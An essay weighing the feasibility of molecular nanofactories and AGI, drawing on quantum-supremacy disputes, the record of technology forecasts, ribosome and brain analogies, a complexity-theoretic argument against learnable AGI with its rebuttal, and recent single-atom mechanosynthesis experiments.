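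In October 2019 Google announced "quantum supremacy", meaning that a quantum computer had done something no ordinary computer could feasibly do. Its Sycamore chip, which had 53 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), ran a random sequence of operations and produced strings of 53 ones and zeros, some of which should come up more often than others. According to *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020), this took Sycamore 200 seconds, and Google estimated that the world's most powerful supercomputer would take 10,000 years.

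Google scored the output with this formula:

*F* = 2ⁿ⟨*P*(*x*)⟩ − 1

Here *n* is the number of qubits and ⟨*P*(*x*)⟩ is the average probability, on a perfect machine, of the strings that the chip produced. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect machine scores about 1. Sycamore scored about 0.002, as if it worked perfectly one time in 500 and guessed otherwise, but Google collected enough samples to distinguish the score clearly from zero.

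The weak point was the figure of 10,000 years, which Google had estimated from the best method it knew and which a better method could reduce. Researchers at Alibaba and the University of Michigan soon cut the time for moderately sized versions of the task from years to minutes. They expected quantum hardware to keep developing for a while "without an unequivocal first demonstration".

*Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2021) then addressed the full task. It represents the circuit as a network of linked tables of numbers, which a computer multiplies together. Cutting some of the links makes the calculation much easier but less accurate, and the answer only had to score above 0.002. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review, reports a score of 0.0037 after about fifteen hours on 512 graphics processors. Reviewers called this a weak refutation, because Sycamore was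 still faster. In 2024 another group used 1,432 processors to produce three million samples in 86.4 seconds. Sycamore had needed 200 seconds for one million, so the ordinary computers were about seven times as fast.

The chip had done what Google said it did, but Google's claim about every other computer failed. To support that claim, Google, like Smalley, had to rule out every alternative. Google and others have since made similar claims for larger chips, which better algorithms could also refute.

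### Five standards

The claims that lasted met most of five conditions: a threshold was stated beforehand, outsiders took the measurements, independent groups replicated the result, the effect was well above the measurement error, and the disputed step itself was tested.

| Claim | Threshold stated beforehand | Outside measurement | Independent replication | Well above error | Tested the disputed step |
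|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright flights, 1903–05 | None agreed | A few local witnesses | Not until 1906 | Yes, by 1905 | Yes |
| Chicago Pile-1, 1942 | Yes, *k* above 1 | Very little | Yes, in Moscow in 1946 | Yes | Yes |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes, staying in orbit | Yes, worldwide | Yes, within four months | Yes, three months aloft | Yes |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | No | Mostly found nothing | Failed | No | No, too few neutrons |
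| Quantum supremacy, 2019 | Yes | Yes, from published data | Yes, in China in 2021 | Yes | No, the rival's time was an estimate |
| Laser fusion, 2022 | Yes, gain above 1 | Several separate instruments | Only at the same facility | Yes | Yes |

Failing to meet some standards matters more than failing to meet others. Physicists accept the 2022 fusion shot although no other laboratory has a laser that could repeat it, because several instruments agreed and the facility has since done better. Google's quantum computing experiment looked strong by four of the standards, but the dispute was over its comparison with ordinary computers, which rested only on a calculation. Moriarty's hydrogen test does well on this last standard, direct evidence for the disputed step. The test would produce nothing useful, but the half a watt produced by the first nuclear reactor in Chicago wasn't useful either.

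The same questions apply to the mechanosynthesis experiments of 2026 and to claims about present AI systems.

### When people disagree about the test

These standards depend on both sides accepting the test. The British sociologist Harry Collins studied what happens when they don't. His main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that large aluminium cylinders in his laboratory had picked up gravitational waves. Other groups built cylinders and found nothing, but Weber could reply that their detectors were not good enough. To judge a detector, physicists had to know whether there were waves for it to find, and they needed a good detector to find that out. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins called this circular problem the experimenter's regress.

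Collins concluded that an experimental result alone cannot end such an argument. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin objected that Weber's critics had ordinary scientific reasons for rejecting his claim. For example, Weber had reported matching signals in his own data and another group's, but because of a mistake about time zones, the two recordings had been made more than four hours apart. Franklin is right that such errors can settle a case, but someone has to find them, and a new field may have no agreed way to check the instrument.

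Cold fusion is an example of the experimenter's regress. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* reports that experimenters at SRI International in the 1990s saw excess heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold, which is hard to maintain. A believer can therefore blame any failure on too little hydrogen. The Google team thought continued scepticism was justified but would not rule the effect out entirely until somebody had explored those conditions further. A believer could escape the regress by naming the threshold in advance and measuring the hydrogen separately from the heat, so that a failure above the threshold would count against the effect.

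Gravitational-wave physicists later found a better way to check their instruments. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO team secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and wrote it up before learning that it was fake. When LIGO recorded a real wave in 2015, physicists already had evidence that the instruments and the team could detect one.

Opponents can also design the experiment together. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting different results on whether people work better towards goals they have helped to set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they planned joint experiments and traced much of the difference to how each of them had given instructions. Moriarty and Freitas partly did this when they argued about the tool, the surface and the use of electric fields before anyone ran the test. Tests of AI are more vulnerable to the regress,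 because people who disagree about what intelligence is will also disagree about how to measure it.

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have their own way of avoiding a yes-or-no argument about whether something "works". NASA began developing technology readiness levels in the 1970s, and the scale now has nine steps:

1. Researchers have observed the basic principles.
2. Somebody has formulated a concept that uses them.
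3. Analysis and experiments support the critical function.
4. A component works in the laboratory.
5. A component works in realistic conditions.
6. A prototype works in realistic conditions.
7. A prototype works in its actual operating environment.
8. The finished system has passed its tests.
9. The system has succeeded in real use.

Tsiolkovsky's rocket of 1903 was at level 2, and Goddard's vacuum tests brought one part of it to level 3. Cold fusion never properly reached level 1. The nanofactory is at level 2. A successful mechanosynthesis experiment can bring one of its functions to level 3, but it can't raise the level of the whole factory, because a system is no more ready than its least ready essential part.

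The scale suits AGI less well. Chatbots are at level 9 as chatbots, since hundreds of millions of people use them, but an assessor can rate an AGI only after deciding what the finished system is supposed to do. The scale also doesn't measure the time between levels. A technology can go from 2 to 9 within a few years under wartime spending, or stay at 2 forever.

### The cases nobody remembers

Rockets, aeroplanes and reactors are famous because they worked. For each of them there were also confident proposals that failed, but people rarely cite those when arguing about feasibility. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found similarly selective use of examples in arguments about long-range forecasting, where writers who think it works list a few forecasts that look prescient and sceptics list a few that failed.

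A better method is to check every item on a complete list of old forecasts. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel to assess the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel gave high ratings to the forecasts that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. It rated months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) estimates that about 45 per cent of the forecasts were judged accurate and argues that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90 to 95 per cent.

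Military forecasters seem to have done better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior army scientists to assess 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about the year 2020. The scientists judged whether each technology had reached level 8, with partial credit for near misses. Level 9 was left out because a weapon can be ready for use without having been used in a war. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap, with about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct and fewer than half of the others.

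This is a poor reason for optimism about AGI or pessimism about nanofactories, because a better radio is not much like a general intelligence, and progress in computing had followed a steady trend that forecasters could extend. The study also excluded vague forecasts and did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody had forecast.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that quantitative methods and shorter horizons gave better results. Kott and Perconti report that only 14 per cent of the forecasts in that study for eleven or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 per cent of the shorter ones. Much of the difference between 14 per cent and Kott and Perconti's 0.76 probably comes from the scoring. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's length from the forecast date,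 whereas Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, so they would count a technology that arrived ten years early as a success even though Fye's team would not.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a larger study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, collected 761 forecasts precise enough to assess and checked 435 of them. Those 435 did better than uninformed guesses and were as likely to be too early as too late. Open Philanthropy was not convinced by the model of guessing used for comparison, and it complained that old forecasts rarely state the forecaster's confidence. Many are also too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, for example, leaves unclear whether a chess program would count.

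*Futurism's Track Record* offers a more favourable generalisation, that futurists judge what will be feasible far better than educated opinion does but are often too optimistic about dates. This would strongly favour Drexler. However, it presents the generalisation as an impression from reading a lot of history, and histories of invention mostly cover inventions that worked.

Selection bias can occur even when forecasts are recorded and scored. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a study that checked its nominated topics by the prizes they later won, but did not report how many of its nominations had succeeded or how many successes it had missed. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) identifies another problem. When people forecast when something will happen, the events that come early are scored first, so for a while the forecasters who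 expected them early look better than they are. This bias appears in data from the forecasting site Metaculus. Sealing forecasts and judging all of them on fixed dates would avoid both problems.

Some forecasts about nanotechnology and AI did give dates, so the 30 per cent rule can be applied to them. The rule extends the deadline for Simon's 1965 forecast of AI within twenty years to 1991. For molecular nanotechnology, it extends Yudkowsky's guess of 2010 to 2013 and Drexler's figure of 2015 to 2021. All three forecasts failed even with the extra time. About six in seven of the long-range technology forecasts that Fye's team checked also failed by this rule, so these misses are good evidence against the forecasters' timing but only weak evidence against the feasibility of the technologies.

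## Whether cells and brains prove the machines possible

Advocates of both technologies say that nature has already built an example. Cells contain molecular machines that assemble other molecules to a plan, and human brains are generally intelligent. The two arguments have the same form:

1. Cells build precise molecules, and brains think.
2. Cells and brains are physical systems that obey the ordinary laws of physics.
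3. Therefore people could make a system that does the same.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that such a system would work even if it had not grown or evolved. There is some evidence for this. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* mentions, biologists had built a polio virus from scratch by 2002. An exact copy of a cell or a brain, if anyone could make one, would presumably work too.

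But few advocates want to copy a cell or a brain. A nanofactory would be stiff and dry, whereas cells are soft and wet, and an AGI would probably run on computer chips. Cells and brains support the case for such machines only if these differences don't matter, which somebody has to show separately. A natural example also doesn't show how to build the machine, since people watched birds for thousands of years before learning to fly.

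### How a ribosome builds a protein

The ribosome is the advocates' best example because it follows a program. This cluster of RNA and protein, about 20 nanometres across, moves along a strand of messenger RNA, which is a copy of a gene. Each group of three chemical letters on the strand, called a codon, either specifies one of twenty amino acids or is a signal to stop.

Enzymes load the amino acids onto small adaptor molecules called transfer RNAs, which drift into the ribosome at random. Most don't fit. When the letters on one pair with the codon, the ribosome holds its amino acid against the end of the growing chain until a bond forms, then moves along by one codon. The finished chain folds into a protein, often without help.

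Ribosomes in bacteria join as many as 20 amino acids a second, and those in human cells about five. Roughly one amino acid in every 1,000 to 10,000 is wrong. At the bacterial speed, a protein of 300 amino acids takes 15 seconds to make, and between 74 and 97 per cent of the copies contain no mistake. Each amino acid arrives on an adaptor molecule, which the ribosome matches against the genetic message. A single check would let through more errors, so the ribosome checks each adaptor twice. The cell spends fuel between the checks to keep them separate. If a wrong adaptor passes each check one time in 100, it passes both one time in 10,000. The physicist John Hopfield worked out this scheme, called kinetic proofreading, in 1974.

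Ribosomes are working molecular machines, so the early critics who thought that heat or quantum effects ruled out all such machines were wrong. Freitas and Merkle also argue against Smalley that a ribosome positions amino acids and releases them, so neither fat fingers nor sticky fingers can prevent every kind of positional assembly. Their case is strengthened by laboratory measurements showing that the ribosome makes the bond between amino acids form about ten million times faster than it would in plain water, mainly by holding the two ends together in a suitable position.

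*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* goes further and argues that if positional methods can build proteins, there is no clear reason why they could not build other precise structures, including diamond. This is a fair answer to the claim that positional assembly is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that any particular reaction on diamond works. A ribosome makes one new bond to extend a flexible chain, whereas a carbon atom inside a diamond needs four bonds, all in the right directions.

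| | Ribosome | Proposed nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Water | Vacuum or dry gas |
| Parts | Twenty standard amino acids | Small reactive molecules |
| Delivery | Random motion | Conveyors |
| Product | A chain that folds | A stiff solid, bonded in three dimensions |
| Speed of one machine | Up to about 20 amino acids a second | More than a million operations a second |
| Errors | One in 1,000 to 10,000 | As rare as in computer switching |

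The proposed machine would be some 50,000 times as fast as the ribosome. Some enzymes do reach a million reactions a second. Carbonic anhydrase, for example, combines carbon dioxide with water at about that rate, but it repeats one reaction on small molecules and follows no program. Cells therefore provide examples of the speed and of the programming, but not of both in one machine.

The ribosome's accuracy would also be far too low. If a machine built the 100-nanometre diamond cube described earlier with one error in 10,000, about 17,600 of its atoms would be wrong. Cells tolerate this error rate because most proteins are short and the cell breaks down many of the faulty ones. A nanofactory would have to be more accurate or have its own way to discard bad parts.

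Biology helps the advocates most on self-copying. In 2001 Vogel, a critic quoted by Freitas and Merkle, wrote that a man-made robot able to move about, recognise complex chemical surroundings and copy itself would "remain the fabric of dreams". A bacterium does all of these things. Well-fed *E. coli* can double in about twenty minutes, not much longer than the fifteen that Gubrud reported for assemblers. At that rate, a kilogram of bacteria would produce another kilogram well within the three hours that Drexler allowed for a kilogram of product, so making goods that fast is not physically absurd. But the bacteria make only more bacteria, and each cell uses tens of thousands of slow ribosomes to do it.

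### Soft machines and hard ones

In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, Jones drew the opposite lesson from biology to the one advocates draw. They reason that if blind evolution could make motors out of soft proteins, engineers using diamond should do far better. Jones replied that this ignores how proteins make use of random collisions and sticky surfaces. Proteins change shape easily, and they assemble themselves because random motion brings their sticky patches together.

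Kinesin, for example, is a protein that hauls cargo around the cell. It has two feet and walks along a track in steps of eight nanometres. When one foot comes loose, random motion swings it about until it catches the next site on the track. The cell's fuel, a molecule called ATP, makes forward steps much more likely than backward ones. Each ATP molecule supplies only about twenty times the thermal energy *kT*, so a designer who tried to suppress all the random motion would lose a useful source of movement.

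Drexler replies that evolution could never have reached his designs, however good they are, because it proceeds by small changes and the organism has to survive each one. A cell can gain a new enzyme quite easily, because the molecules the enzyme acts on will drift to it. In a factory with conveyors, a new machine is useless until something brings it parts and takes away what it makes, so several changes would have to happen at once. Freitas and Merkle make a similar point about time. Nature took about 0.8 billion years to produce bacteria, and some critics inferred that people could not design a self-copying assembler in any reasonable time. Freitas and Merkle answer that, by this logic, a Boeing 747 is even less likely, because 4.6 billion years passed before one appeared. They reject the comparison because human engineers, unlike nature, "can act with purpose."

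This explains why the absence of diamond machinery in nature is weak evidence against it. But it also weakens the argument from cells, because if a nanofactory is so unlike a cell that evolution could not have produced one, then cells are not examples of nanofactories. An advocate can still use cells to show that molecular machines work, but has to rely on calculation to show that hard, dry ones would work too, which is the part Jones disputes.

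Evolution has produced some hard materials. Diatoms build silica shells, and some bacteria grow tiny magnetite crystals that they use as compasses. The organisms control where and how the crystals grow without placing each atom, and the moving parts of their molecular machines are still soft. This pattern fits Jones's reading, but it comes from watery cells and may not hold in a vacuum.

Ribosomes are more useful to Drexler as tools than as an analogy. In its answer to Smalley, the Foresight Institute cited a 1994 article in which Drexler compared enzymes with mechanosynthesis and expected some future tools to surround their reactants much as enzymes do. But protein designers already use living cells to make molecules that never existed in nature, which gives the early stages of his route a working production method.

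### From the brain to the computer

Brains show that a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms and using about 20 watts can have human intelligence. The conclusion that a computer could have it too requires the further premise that a computer can carry out whatever brain functions produce intelligent behaviour. As Bishop (2021) states the inference, if computers can model the brain adequately, it should be possible to program them to act like minds.

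There is a reasonable case that a computer could reproduce what a brain does. Given enough time and memory, a computer can approximate the known laws governing the chemistry of nerve cells as closely as anyone likes. Brains are also noisy, so their behaviour is unlikely to depend on perfect precision. But knowing that such a program is possible doesn't show how to write it. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 nerve cells, and decades of work since have produced only partial simulations of its behaviour.

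Some researchers question whether brains are general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports a dispute between LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". The dispute hardly matters if AGI only has to match people, because human brains already perform at that level.

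The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the premise about computation. His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of mathematical rules that a computer could follow and that is strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that cannot be proved by those rules. Penrose holds that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so human mathematical thought cannot be a computation. If Penrose is right, people have some abilities that no ordinary computer will ever have.

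Most logicians and computer scientists don't accept Penrose's argument. The mathematician can be sure of the statement only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about rules as complicated as those that might describe a human brain. People also make mistakes, so the rules that describe their reasoning may not be consistent. Even if the argument were right, it would not rule out every artificial mind. Penrose thinks the brain uses physics that computers cannot imitate, and a machine that used the same physics might think.

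The philosopher John Searle objected to a different claim, that running a program is enough for understanding. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. By matching symbols, he could give answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Because Searle assumed the answers were good, his argument doesn't rule out a system that meets the usual definition of AGI. He could still say that nothing in such a system understood anything.

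### A claimed proof that machine learning cannot succeed

Freitas and Merkle observe that a rigorous proof of impossibility is valuable because researchers can then stop trying. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim something close to such a proof for AGI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be computation and that a program equal to a person may exist, but they deny that anyone could find it by machine learning within a realistic time.

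They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* ones and zeros, and each behaviour is another string. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set that a person might show in situation *s*. The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies this condition:

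Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the chance that the program picks a human-like behaviour. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by a random guess, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. If people might do 5 things out of a possible 100, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent might be good enough. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and need not succeed on every attempt. The conditions guarantee that a suitable program exists. The argument is that a task that is hopeless under such generous conditions must also be hopeless in reality.

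The proof depends on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each pair a string with a single bit, along with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts the bit every time or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

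van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that a fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists. A solver could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the learner the examples, treating each string as a situation and each bit as a behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect one exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

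This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. The researchers therefore conclude that no fast learner exists. "Intractable" can mean, for example, that a method needs 2ⁿ steps. At *n* = 100, a processor doing 10¹⁵ steps a second would take about 40 million years. The researchers infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and they extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception.

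The proof's weak point is the range of examples the learner must handle. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia's task is described as learning from human behaviour, while the proof needs a learner that works on any examples a computer could generate efficiently. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary; chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and the images people respond to have a regular structure. A learner that did well on human behaviour might fail completely on the examples in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, in which case step 1 would produce nothing useful.

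Guerzhoy shows the flaw by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, but the proof would show that no computer could learn to classify those photographs, which a neural network did in 2012. It would even show that no computer could learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The theorem does establish that some patterns are too hard for any fast learner, as computer scientists had known for decades.

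The argument fails despite its generous conditions. They make the engineer's task easier in several ways, but requiring success on arbitrary examples makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the result is easier than the real task. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely, show that its particular structure is hard to learn, and allow for learners whose design suits the data, as the design of the 2012 network suited photographs. One approach is to look for human behaviour that no program could learn. A person encrypting messages with a secret random key would qualify, but Guerzhoy doubts that such cases are interesting, because failing to guess a secret key is hardly a lack of intelligence. His objection invalidates the proof, but he doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is achievable.

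I think the objection succeeds.

Existing language models also make the researchers' wider conclusion hard to accept. The researchers say that present AI systems miss even the theorem's low standard, yet language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. This suggests that human text is one of the easier patterns to learn, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how the effort grows as situations become more complex.

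The two sides have not moved closer to agreement since. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof. The same year, van Rooij repeated the claim that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University press release about a new paper. The release doesn't discuss the objection about human data.

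Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an existence proof about how language users can be produced. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either an absurdly unlikely event happened here or the widely held belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is wrong. He finds it easier to doubt that belief.

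A good answer to this is that evolution had no target. Whatever minds it produced would have counted as a success, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to match behaviour that is already fixed, which can be much harder. But the same answer limits what even a repaired proof could show about AGI, because an AGI has to do what people can do, but not necessarily in the same way. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player and often choose moves that no human would.

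## What laboratories have shown about building with single atoms

The ribosome does not show whether a machine could do controlled chemistry on a stiff, dry surface. Physicists were already working on such surfaces, one atom at a time, before Drexler published *Nanosystems*. They first slid atoms around and later broke and made bonds. In 2026 a company in Ottawa reported that it had built small carbon structures by mechanical positioning.

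### From sliding atoms to breaking bonds

In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, physicists at IBM, spelled the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp metal tip within about a nanometre of a surface and applies a voltage, driving a tiny current across the gap. The current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can trace single atoms. Xenon hardly bonds to nickel, so the tip could drag an atom along, and at 4 kelvin the atom stayed where the tip left it. Eigler and Schweizer showed that people could position atoms, but their experiment involved almost no chemistry.

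Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois used the same kind of microscope in the 1990s to break strong bonds at chosen places. They started with silicon whose surface atoms were capped with hydrogen, then knocked hydrogen atoms off with electrons from the microscope's tip. Each missing hydrogen leaves a silicon atom with an unused bond, called a dangling bond, that is ready to react. Researchers have since let gas molecules settle on such spots to make single-atom transistors. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, point out, however, that the gas molecules arrive in random orientations and that precise placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

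In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues in Berlin used an STM tip to drive every step of a chemical reaction. Electrons from the tip cut the iodine off two iodobenzene molecules on a copper surface. The tip then pushed the two carbon rings together, and another burst of electrons joined them. When the tip pulled one end of the new molecule, the other end followed, which indicated that the rings had bonded. The team had made a carbon-carbon bond between two chosen molecules a quarter of a century before the Ottawa work, but electrons supplied the energy and the molecules lay flat on the metal.

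In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka removed a single silicon atom from a surface by pressing gently on it with the tip of an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between the tip and the surface. They also put an atom into the hole. No voltage was present, so mechanical force alone broke and made the bonds. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues found that a tip could swap its end atom for one in the surface. They wrote the letters "Si" with twelve silicon atoms in a layer of tin, at room temperature, in about an hour and a half.

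The Osaka experiments were already mechanosynthesis on a generous definition, but the tip was a problem. Experimenters often prepare a tip by touching it to a surface, so they seldom know exactly which atoms are at its end or how those atoms are arranged. Because the tip is one of the reagents, this uncertainty makes it hard to repeat a reaction or design the next one.

### An inverted microscope

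The Ottawa company, CBN Nano Technologies, grew out of the group that produced the theory. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main experimental papers. Damian Allis, one of its principal scientists, joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought that firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. According to *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), on Allis's website Somewhereville, the last of the earlier papers on diamondoid mechanosynthesis came out in 2011, and patent applications then replaced journal articles. That helps to explain why titotal found so little laboratory work in 2023.

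The company's first experimental paper, from August 2025, described making molecular tools that stand upright on a surface. The researchers deposited molecules on silicon, each containing a germanium atom with four short arms, and each arm was a carbon atom carrying iodine. Three arms attached to the surface and the fourth pointed away from it. Removing the iodine from the fourth arm would expose a reactive carbon group that a second surface could approach. Microscope images, X-ray measurements and calculations supported this arrangement, but the researchers did not use the tool to build anything.

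Barrera and colleagues followed in December with a method for using such tools, called inverted-mode STM. In an ordinary STM, a sharp tip moves over a flat sample. Here the moving part is a silicon chip with a pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating at 1,200 °C for five minutes rounds the top of the pyramid and leaves a clean, flat crystal terrace tens of nanometres across. Tall molecules scattered over the sample underneath serve as the sharp tips. As the terrace passes over a molecule, current flows through it and the microscope records an image of the terrace. The operator can then move to another molecule and image the same patch again, in effect changing the tip without losing the place.

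This arrangement deals with the problem of the unknown tip because physicists understand the flat silicon surface well and chemists designed the molecule. The molecule's body is a small cage of atoms arranged as in diamond, with germanium in place of one carbon. Its three legs end in oxygen atoms that bond to the sample. Its top is a pair of carbon atoms joined by a triple bond, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. Raising the voltage to about 4 volts removes the iodine and leaves the outer carbon atom free to react. Ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon-iodine bonds, changed the images in the same way, which gave the researchers a separate reason to think the iodine had come off.

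They tested the tool on hydrogen. With the voltage at zero, they moved the chip 200 picometres (0.2 nanometres) towards the molecule, withdrew it and took another image. They repeated this, going 50 picometres deeper each time. In the example they describe in detail, the hydrogen atom crossed to the tool at 350 picometres, leaving a new dangling bond at the chosen site, which they confirmed with a second molecule. This worked in 27 of 28 trials. It is very nearly the experiment Moriarty had asked for two decades earlier, with the same reactive end on the tool, except that the hydrogen came off silicon rather than diamond.

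The energies support the claim that motion drove the reaction. Barrera and colleagues calculated that the hydrogen atom has about 2 electronvolts less energy on the tool, but that a barrier of 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer when the surfaces are farther apart. (Breaking a strong chemical bond takes roughly three to six electronvolts.) At 4 kelvin that barrier is about 3,500 times the thermal energy *kT*, so heat could not have pushed the atom over it. Bringing the surfaces together shrinks the barrier until it disappears.

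### Placing carbon on prepared silicon

A machine that builds things has to add atoms, not just remove them. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported adding atoms with the same molecule, this time leaving its two carbon atoms on the silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*).

On the silicon surface that they used, the atoms pair up, and the pairs form long rows with troughs between them. Hydrogen caps every atom. The work went as follows, at 4 kelvin and in a very high vacuum:

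1. Voltage pulses removed two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, leaving two dangling bonds.
2. Away from the site, a higher voltage stripped the iodine from a tool molecule.
3. The operator lined up the tool with the midpoint between the dangling bonds, set the voltage to zero and switched off the automatic height control.
4. The chip approached the tool and withdrew. After each attempt the operator took an image, then went 50 picometres deeper, which is less than half the length of the two-carbon unit.
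5. When the image and the height of the tool changed, the operator moved the chip to a fresh molecule and examined the site with that.

For these structures, the site and the tool were therefore prepared electrically, and only the transfer was mechanical. The preparation need not be electrical, since the earlier experiment removed hydrogen by motion alone.

Simulations suggest what happens in the gap. As the surfaces approach, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the two uncapped silicon atoms. As they separate, the chain comes under tension and the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The two carbon atoms briefly stand upright on the silicon, then topple across the trough and bond to the silicon atom on the other side. These intermediate stages were not observed, because they are far too brief for an STM to record.

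The researchers repeated the cycle with a new tool each time and placed nine of these units, 18 carbon atoms in all, in an X. They also aimed a fresh tool at a unit already in place. The new pair of carbon atoms joined the old one to form a four-carbon chain across the trough, a structure that Cowie and colleagues say nobody had reported before. This is the paper's most important result, because building anything out of carbon requires attaching carbon to carbon as well as to silicon. The structures survived days or weeks of further scanning in the cold.

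The longest sequence that the researchers repeated often enough to measure ends with two four-carbon chains side by side. It takes four transfers.

| Starting point | Intended product | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dangling bonds | One two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| One unit beside a prepared site | Two units | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
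| Two units | One four-carbon chain and one unit | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| One chain and one unit | Two four-carbon chains | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

In total, 327 of 351 attempts gave the intended product. This is hard to reconcile with Smalley's prediction that an arm pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. The tool also released its carbon, so the sticky fingers problem did not arise here. The company's results so far are more consistent with his other remark, that the list of reliable reactions would be very short. It lists four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, attaching a two-carbon unit to silicon, and attaching a two-carbon unit to another one.

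In nine of the 24 failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off a neighbouring site instead of delivering its carbon. Most of the others happened only once, and nobody could explain them. One other kind of failure recurred, during the last of the four steps. The researchers suspect that the tool sometimes bonded to the finished chain beside it, or that the new chain bonded to its neighbour before it could settle, either of which would be a result of crowding.

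### Identifying two carbon atoms

An STM image maps where electrons flow easily but doesn't identify the elements present, so researchers who see a new dark patch on the silicon still have to work out what it is. Cowie and colleagues identify theirs as two carbon atoms on several grounds. The patch has the shape and symmetry predicted by a simulated image of two carbon atoms. It is centred on a trough, unlike known defects in the surface. The tool's images also change in a characteristic way after it gives up its carbon, because the end of the molecule is then different. They change in a different way when the tool picks up hydrogen.

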